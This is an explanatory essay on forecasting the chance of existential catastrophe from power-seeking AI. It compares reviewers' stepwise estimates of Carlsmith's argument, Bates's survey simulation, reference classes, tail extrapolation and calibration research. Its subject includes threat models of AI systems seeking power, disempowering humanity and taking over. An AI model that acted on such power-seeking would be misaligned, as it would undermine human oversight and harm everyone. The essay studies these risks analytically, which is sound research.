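Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters, AI researchers and others to review the report. The reviewers were not a representative sample of any group. One of them was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), he arrived at 77% from a shorter, three-step version, and thought even that was a bit low. The table gives his quick answers to the six-step version as percentages.

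| Reviewer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
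| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
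| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |

The reviewers gave their own overall figures, which don't always equal the product of the probabilities they gave each step. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, not the 65% he gave overall, and Soares's multiply to 69%. Both worried that long chains of steps lower estimates, and Soares had predicted that his six-step total would be lower than his three-step one.

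Once again, a few people account for most of the range. Without the two reviewers who gave the lowest estimates, the range is 0.4% to 77%, a little over two orders of magnitude.

Thorstad and Kokotajlo both answered all six questions, so it is possible to divide up the gap between them. The products of their steps differ by a factor of about two million, or 6.3 orders of magnitude:

| Step | Kokotajlo's figure divided by Thorstad's | Orders of magnitude | Share of the gap |
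|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 1.03 | 0.01 | under 1% |
| 2. Incentives | 4.5 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 3. Difficulty of building safe systems | 750 | 2.88 | 46% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 3 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 190 | 2.28 | 36% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Two steps account for 82% of the gap. Thorstad is also lower on steps 2 and 4, but if those were the only real differences, the totals would differ by a factor of only 14. The two agree almost exactly on whether such systems will be feasible and whether losing power to them would be a catastrophe.

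Thorstad's very low figure for step 3 reflects his doubts about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with all sorts of goals would find power useful and so try to get it. If that idea is wrong, avoiding power-seeking systems may not be hard. In his review, he asked for a more positive argument for it. Five years later, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examined the leading defences and concluded that none establishes the idea in a form strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. He separately doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent (step 5).

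Lifland and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, disagree on all six steps. Lifland's total is nearly 60 times Aschenbrenner's. Lifland's estimate is higher on every step, but never by more than a factor of four. Settling any one step would therefore leave most of their disagreement in place.

Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrive at 2%, but they disagree about the individual steps. Wallace gives the systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070 and, if the first three steps happen, a 95% chance of doing enormous damage. The engineer puts these chances at 90% and 10%.

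The reviewers would also react very differently to the same news. Most of them wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If it became certain that companies could build such systems by 2070, and every other answer stayed the same, Wallace's estimate would rise from 2% to 17%, the engineer's would barely change, and Thorstad's would rise only to 0.00003%. (Wallace might well revise his other answers, since he suspects that people can't learn to build these systems without also learning a good deal about their goals.) Progress in AI can therefore settle arguments about step 1 without bringing the lowest and highest estimates much closer together.

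### Does disaster or survival need everything to go right?

Soares objected to the argument's structure as well as its numbers. He thought it invited the multiple-stage fallacy, because people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to put every step near 50%. At exactly 50% per step, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the format.

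Carlsmith anticipated this. In an appendix, he condenses the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also restates the argument as a list of ways things could turn out fine, and gets a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The positive version didn't help, in Soares's view, because any single item on the list would be enough for safety, so disaster would still require every step. He wanted a list of things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive. His examples were at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously (60%), though he said the numbers were not his own.

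Those three numbers are enough to show what the choice of tree does. Treat the conditions as independent, and put survival at the top with an AND gate below it:

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5% survival, so 77.5% catastrophe.

Now put catastrophe at the top, and let it require all three conditions to fail:

0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 5% catastrophe.

Both trees use the same beliefs about time, difficulty and culture. Their results differ because the first tree counts all the mixed cases as catastrophes, while the second counts them all as survival. These cases, where some conditions hold and others fail, make up 72.5% of the probability. The results nearly match the two men's own totals, but this is a coincidence.

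Neither is likely to be right, so a forecaster has to estimate how often the mixed cases end in catastrophe. If a third of them do, the answer is about 29% whichever event is at the top. Carlsmith made essentially this point in his reply to Soares. He saw some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, and some chance that a not very competent research community would solve an easy version of the problem, so the probability that all three conditions are necessary is well below 100%.

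The gap between the two trees also depends on whether the conditions are correlated. If one underlying factor decided all three, so that they held or failed together as far as their probabilities allow, the mixed cases would shrink to 25%. The two trees would then give much closer estimates, 50% and 25%.

Carlsmith thinks some claims really do have many necessary parts. Multiplying probabilities is uncontroversial, for example, when the forecast is that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. It takes skill to divide an argument where the real uncertainties lie and to make any hidden common factor a separate step. He considers his own six steps close to the minimum for almost any story of this kind of disaster. Most of them do look hard to avoid, but the list leaves out a disaster in which safe systems are easy to build and someone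 builds a dangerous one anyway.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) He argues that for humanity to survive, at least one leading organisation must have a workable plan and enough time, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. He accepts that these conditions are correlated, which makes survival more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. But he thinks they all depend on humanity's general competence, of which he has a low opinion, mainly citing the response to COVID-19.

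That concession weakens the appeal to a long list. If most of the items depend on competence, adding more hardly changes the answer, and the reader has to judge one broad question about how people will behave. In a comment on the post, titotal pointed out that the list also treats the success of an early rogue AI as close to certain without stating this as a premise. Carlsmith gives the corresponding step a 40% probability.

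### Bates's simulation

Carlsmith and his reviewers mostly gave a single number for each step. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist by background, argued that this hides something important. Bates adapted the six steps by assuming that someone invents advanced AI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a step to exclude cases where people deliberately set an AI to do something catastrophic. Bates then surveyed 42 people on the adapted steps, recruiting them through websites where people regularly discuss AI risk.

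The average answers for each step ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. The long chain gave the lower figure, as Soares would expect, but not by much. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the gap was wider, with a product of 29.6% and an average direct estimate of 39.1%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations instead of using averages. Each simulation separately picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and around one in 20 were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting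 the result back into a probability.

The simulated totals cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a total of about 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

Critics in the online discussion disputed the 1.6% but not that arithmetic. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The probability of catastrophe is then the ordinary mean, 25%, and 1,000 independent gambles of this kind would produce, on average, 250 disasters. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, and an insurer who set premiums at that figure would lose money.

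The ordinary mean of Bates's simulation was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. The highest results alone rule out 1.6% as the overall probability, because if 5% of the weight is on risks of at least 50%, those cases contribute at least 2.5 percentage points.

Bates replied that both kinds of average are only snapshots of the distribution, and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric one. Bates's main point was that the distribution's shape matters, because people should prepare differently for a low-risk world and a high-risk one. For example, the owner of a house with roughly a 10% risk of fire each year might learn from a builder that one local electrician did terrible work, and that any house he wired has a 50% risk while the others have 1%. The owner should then find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to replace it or do nothing.

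This is a good argument for investigating which world we live in, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right number for someone who has to decide before the investigation is finished. It also depends on the assumption that the spread of answers describes possible worlds, whereas the simulation samples parts of 42 people's opinions and recombines them.

Mixing different forecasters' answers can itself lower the average estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks each step's probability at random from one of the two, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly all the simulated forecasters are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, unlike either of the original two. Bates agreed that correlation between steps was the method's biggest weakness,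 but found only modest correlations in the survey and expected the general pattern to hold.

The pattern holds, but the numbers change considerably. When each respondent's six answers were kept together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.7% to about 17%, and the geometric figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. When Bates left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric figure rose to around 7%. A handful of very low answers had pulled it down substantially, as they do in the reviewers' table.

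### Narrower harms

The same technique is on firmer ground when the harm is more limited. An analyst of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for instance, can estimate the yearly damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 criminal groups each attempt 10 cyberattacks a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, the total damage is $200 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the damage triples to $600 million. An analyst can further split the success rate into the chances of getting into a network, gaining wider access, and stealing or locking the data.

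Cyberattacks happened before AI could help with them, so researchers can estimate the starting values from past records, though these are incomplete. They can also measure part of the change AI makes by having people attack a practice network with and without an AI system, and they can check a forecast against the next year's losses. The number of attackers and the size of the largest losses are harder to estimate, because criminals don't report themselves and some victims don't report attacks. Errors still multiply across the steps, but there are fewer steps where reasonable estimates can range from 0.1% to 75%.

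Forecasters also seem to agree more about limited harms, since the LEAP experts and superforecasters gave similar median forecasts for an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

Better models of such harms would help mainly with Carlsmith's fourth step, which concerns damage over $1 trillion. They would help much less with the fifth, where Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's estimates differ by a factor of 190, because records of smaller attacks can't settle the disagreement about what happens at that scale. Carlsmith expects that a trillion-dollar disaster would often frighten governments into acting. Soares doubts there would be many such disasters, because he thinks an AI able to do that much damage would need only slightly more ability to kill everyone.

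## What can be inferred about an event that has never happened

When engineers disagreed about how likely reactor accidents were, thousands of reactor-years of operation eventually ruled out the most extreme estimates. Forecasters can't collect a similar record for human extinction, because it can happen only once. It hasn't happened yet, but that fact is compatible with nearly all the estimates people have given.

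### How much a clean record rules out

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. They use the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients has the side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A trial of 300 patients with no cases of liver failure therefore can't exclude a risk of 1 in 100.

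The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events at all. If each trial has probability p and the trials are independent, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a ceiling, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to classify side effects can make some look more common than they are.

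If a danger has existed for 80 years without causing a catastrophe, as is roughly true of nuclear weapons, the ceiling on the annual probability of one is a little under 4%.

| Yearly probability | Chance of 80 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.2% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.9999992% |

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is some evidence against an estimate of 10% a year. It barely helps to choose between estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year, which are a million times apart, because forecasters who gave either one would have expected no catastrophe by now. Lowering the 95% upper bound on the annual probability to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Lowering it to 1 in 10 billion would take about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

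AI has a much shorter record. For the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the exact formula gives a ceiling of 53% on the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Even those years count as trials only if the systems of the time could have caused one; otherwise, there have been no trials yet.

Humanity's survival is a far longer record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three limits the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones, to about 1 in 67,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 1 in 87,000 limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

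Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that accounting for survivorship bias usually raises their limits by less than a factor of two. The bias arises because only survivors can look back at their record, so a long history might just reflect luck. But if extinction rates were very high, the few species that lasted long enough to do science would mostly have got there early, and their histories would be short. The record becomes uninformative only if a species needs a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, before it can study its past, which the researchers find implausible.

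Humanity's survival so far is therefore evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. The XPT medians of about 0.004% by 2100 equal roughly 1 in 2 million a year, well below all these limits. But the limits don't cover AI, because they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history.

### Choosing a reference class

With no extinctions to count, a forecaster can count something similar and use its frequency as a starting point. But every event belongs to many reference classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that different classes give different probabilities, in a passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026). According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem.

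Often the choice matters little. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data an insurer uses. For AI it matters enormously, as Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, shows by collecting several classes:

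| Reference class | Frequency measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance that humanity dies out | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

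The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, and each row involves further choices. The figure for species depends on whether one looks at large animals after humans arrived or island birds after invasive mammals arrived, and on how one adjusts for humans being an unusual species.

The figures for inventions come mostly from an assumption. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the raw frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior (an initial spread of belief over the possible rates), which gives an estimate of

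0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

after n harmless inventions. That is about 6% after seven and 0.6% after 80, so the same history gives answers ten times apart depending on whether one counts broad categories of invention or individual ones. The 0.5 on top comes from the prior. A sceptic could start from a prior that replaces it with 0.0005, and would get answers about a thousand times lower without contradicting a single observation. Beard and colleagues note that in most sciences the choice of prior hardly matters, because evidence soon outweighs it. With existential risk there is too little evidence for that.

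Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The exercise shows what people have to believe to reach a high or low number. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the sceptical forecasters tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried ones started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

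A reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested an even closer comparison, the other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* and competed for much the same resources. Freitas-Groff agreed and gave the species reference class more weight, but found the actual rate for human species very unclear. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI resembles a rival species or just another invention, so choosing a reference class can't settle it.

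### Extending a curve from smaller disasters

Another approach is to count smaller disasters and extrapolate to larger ones. Terrorism suits this approach because the records are good. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the death tolls fit a power law, in which the share of attacks killing at least x people is about (x/10)^−1.4. The share therefore falls by a factor of about 25 each time x increases tenfold.

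titotal extended a power law of this kind to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction within 50 years. Clauset and Woodard's results reproduce the figure. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the level of 2007, there would be 100,000 in 50 years. About 8.3% of them would kill at least ten people, so the expected number that kill all eight billion is

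100,000 × 0.083 × (8 billion ÷ 10)^−1.4 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹.

titotal advises against taking this seriously. The data stop at the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 2,700 people in New York, and extinction is more than six orders of magnitude further on. On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. If the true line curves down very slightly, titotal says, the answer could be at least a thousand times lower.

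A bend in the line that makes an attack the size of 9/11 in New York only 1.7 times rarer than a straight line predicts can make extinction 1,000 times rarer. This happens if the line curves steadily, so that the shortfall, in orders of magnitude, grows with the square of the distance along the axis. Measured from ten deaths, extinction is 3.65 times as far along the axis as the New York attack, so its shortfall is about 13 times as large.

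Statistical tests can't detect a bend that small in the data. Clauset and Woodard fitted two other curves that bend downwards, and the tests could not distinguish them from the power law. Under the power law, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 during the 40 years was 30%, or 35% when they let the starting point of the curve vary. Under the bending curves, it was 19% and 11%. These differences are moderate for an attack of a size that has already occurred, but they become enormous when the curves are extended to eight billion deaths.

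The trend may also change over time. According to titotal, the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 in different periods. For the same number of attacks with ten deaths, those two values give extinction probabilities 13 orders of magnitude apart. And a curve fitted to attacks with bombs and guns can't show whether anyone will acquire a weapon capable of killing billions.

Extrapolating from small events to large ones works better for asteroids than for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it for asteroids because impacts are purely physical and astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. But titotal points out that nobody has comparable data on whether humanity would manage to deflect a large asteroid. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe existing systems rather than the future ones that worry people.

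### When the argument for a tiny number is wrong

Some forecasters reach a tiny probability by argument instead of by counting. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument itself is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

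Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. It has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.99 + 10⁻³ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the original estimate, and practically all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would leave the total unchanged.

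The formula is a rule of probability, so a critic has to dispute the numbers put into it. A 1% chance of a flaw looks reasonable, perhaps even generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Most of those were rounding and transcription errors, which would rarely overturn a risk estimate. But in 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

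The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends on it completely. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the example becomes:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues applied their reasoning to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. For a collider at Brookhaven in New York, physicists had calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year, based on the similar collisions that cosmic rays cause in space all the time. The calculation took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw overall. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case was in fact flawed,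 because it had not accounted for people only being able to observe a planet that has survived.

Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion. An expert argument can therefore be seriously flawed without hiding any danger, which suggests that the risk from colliders may be very small even if the argument for their safety is flawed. Ord and colleagues think that assuming this without a substantive argument would be overly bold. A sceptic can reply that assuming a risk of 1 in 1,000 also needs an argument.

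They accept that some fears deserve no weight. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but since there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also say that independent arguments help. If two each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

### Whether ignorance justifies several percent

titotal objects to a different habit, that of treating ignorance as a reason to give at least a few percent. Imagine asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is around 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer 700 times too high. In the same way, few people could calculate the chance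 that Vladimir Putin will die next year by slipping on a banana peel, but everyone knows it is tiny.

This conflicts with Ord and colleagues less than it seems to. If there is a 1% chance that the geologists' reasoning about Yellowstone is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 risk if it is, their formula raises the estimate only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,400. A 1% chance of a flaw can never add more than one percentage point. Raising a tiny estimate to 5% would require, for instance, a 50% chance that the argument is wrong and a 10% risk if it is. A floor of several percent therefore needs separate evidence that the danger is substantial.

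Extremely low estimates also need a strong assumption. The lowest non-zero answers in the XPT were around 1 in 100 billion. A forecaster who gives that figure and admits a 1% chance that their reasoning is flawed must believe that the risk is below one in a billion even if it is flawed.

People who lose confidence in an argument fall back on what they would have thought without it, which is often an estimate from a reference class. Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of extinction from AI is one in a billion, again with a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. The total is about 1 in 1,500 if the sceptic falls back on Freitas-Groff's average for the arrival of a more capable species, and about 1 in 1.9 million if they use his average for known extinction threats, so most of the original disagreement remains.

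Yellowstone is an easier case because large eruptions have left traces in the rock, and because most disasters that anyone could name don't happen in a given 50 years. Someone who applies titotal's lesson to AI has to assume that AI extinction belongs with those disasters. titotal's own example of a justified low estimate, the chance that anyone will deliberately steer an asteroid into the Earth this century, relies on more than ignorance. titotal thinks this chance is clearly below 1 in 10,000 because hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, the project would need dozens or hundreds of collaborators, and hitting the planet is harder than missing it.

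Another argument against floors, made in From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, is that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. These figures assume that the coins are fair and tossed independently. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has supplied double-headed coins, the chance of all heads is at least 1 in 1,000, however many coins are tossed. The post reports a similar objection, that a person's judgement about a large system is itself a small, fallible system. It replies that well-confirmed patterns should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method. That reply works for lotteries, where people understand the mechanism and have watched it many times, but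 nobody has watched AI surpass humans.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: induction, deduction and subjective judgement. Induction, or reasoning from past cases, fails because no class of past events is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Deduction needs a trustworthy theory, like the physics used to predict asteroid impacts, and none exists for AI progress or loss of control. They regard subjective judgement as guessing. Ord and colleagues recommend allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this doesn't help, because no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

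Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction, and that scoring rules hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is otherwise equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the questions covered the full range of likelihoods, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably which was better, even under the more sensitive of two common scoring rules.

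They go too far in calling such exaggeration undetectable, because someone could test for it by asking only about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If those forecasts are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens, so if none did, that would be evidence of exaggeration. Their objection about dissimilar events is harder to answer, since we would learn little about AI from those 300 events.

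Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, especially when the burdens fall unevenly, as with limits on the open release of AI models. They don't think a number that nobody can justify provides one. They don't object to academic research on such forecasts or to companies using them.

Karger defended the practice in the 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He said that people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts but usually leave them unstated. Congressional hearings on AI, for example, assume that the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly anyone says how big. He argued that published estimates let people say that they are much less worried than the experts, or that the experts have overlooked something, and explain why. Carlsmith likewise attached numbers to his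 six steps partly because he thought they would make disagreement more productive than phrases such as "significant risk".

Karger compared this with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison supports tracking how opinion changes, but it gives little reason to trust extinction forecasts, because inflation forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to obtain good forecasts of very unlikely events.

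*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a different reason for using rough probabilities. Governments can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also an option they can choose. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. By the arithmetic in the first section, a government that turns down a $10 trillion restriction that would halve the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.25%. Ignoring the estimates therefore isn't neutral, though this doesn't make any particular estimate reliable.

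Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that numbers clarify a debate and still deny that they justify a law. Karger came close to agreeing when he told Rodriguez that policymakers find it very hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who explain what drives the risk. American intelligence agencies experimented with crowd forecasts that research had found accurate, but did not build them into their regular reporting, partly because decision-makers wanted to know the reasons behind the forecasts.

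## Overconfidence about very small and very large probabilities

A forecaster who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 in 100 billion, or at 99%, is very sure of the outcome. Nobody can check either estimate against a record of extinctions. But psychologists have often asked people for probabilities on questions with known answers, and people who feel nearly certain are wrong far more often than their stated probabilities imply. Scientists are similarly overconfident about the accuracy of their own measurements.

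### What good calibration means

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 80% to many statements. In the long run, 80% of those statements should be true. If only 70% are true, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are true, the person is underconfident.

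A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts a 30% chance every day, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

Researchers can also test the ranges people give for an unknown number, such as the population of a country. They ask for a low value that the true number has a 1% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. The surprise index is the share of true values that fall outside these ranges, and it should be 2%.

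### Ranges that are too narrow

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran the best-known test of ranges in 1969, with students on Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. They gave different students different instructions for the ends of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues report the results:

| Ends of the range | True values outside | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a lower value, 1% of a higher one | 46% | 2% |
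| 0.1% chance of a lower value, 0.1% of a higher one | 40% | 0.2% |
| Lowest and highest possible values | 47% | 0% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | 38% | not defined |

The true answer fell outside the students' ranges nearly as often when they were supposed to allow for 2 misses in 1,000 as when they were supposed to allow for 20. The students seem to have had some sense of what a very wide range was, but they hardly distinguished a 0.1% tail from a 1% tail. If AI forecasters are similar, one who answers 1 in a million and another who answers 1 in 100 billion may believe nearly the same thing.

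The students were also overconfident about less extreme probabilities. They gave ranges that should have contained the truth half the time, but two-thirds of the true values fell outside them. In a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), Alpert and Raiffa say that telling everyone to widen their ranges isn't good enough, because the errors vary so much between people and between questions.

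Three more groups received a report on their first ten answers and were urged to spread their extreme values further apart. Surprises fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups and from 21% to 9% in the third, which was still more than four times the ideal rate.

In a 1973 experiment, people received the history of every quantity they had to predict, such as eight years of consumer prices, but having this data didn't help much. The true value fell outside the range they gave 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the highest and lowest past values as their range.

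One explanation is anchoring. People start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it when they set the ends of the range. This fits an experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, who asked people about the same unknown quantities in several formats. When people supplied the ends of a 98% range, the truth fell outside it 34% of the time. Others were given a value and estimated the probability that the truth exceeded it, for example that Canada had more than 25 million inhabitants. For them, the equivalent rate was only 5%. The difference is large, though each group had fewer than ten people.

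P(doom) surveys ask for a probability directly, so the most alarming figures from the range experiments probably overstate how badly survey participants are calibrated. The figures are more relevant to anyone who builds an estimate from ranges. Rasmussen's team, for example, gave each failure rate in WASH-1400 a 5% and a 95% limit. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that if experts set such limits too close together at several levels of an analysis, the errors compound instead of cancelling. Two years later, Lewis's committee concluded that WASH-1400 had understated its margins of error.

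Some forecasters are well calibrated. When weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, the ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in another. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, reports that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. All three groups regularly find out whether they were right, whereas forecasters of extinction get no feedback. Even regular feedback isn't always enough. A specialist predicted the attendance at two cinemas for over a year and learned the result each time, yet only 37% of the results fell inside ranges that should have contained half of them.

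### Odds of a million to one

In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about 1% of the time, but they were wrong about 27% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to 1, they were still wrong about 10% of the time.

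Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 99%. If a forecaster who gives a 99% chance of doom is as overconfident as these participants were, the right figure is closer to 73%, which would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 27%. A forecaster who gives doom a 1 in 100 billion chance claims more certainty than even the participants who chose odds of a million to one.

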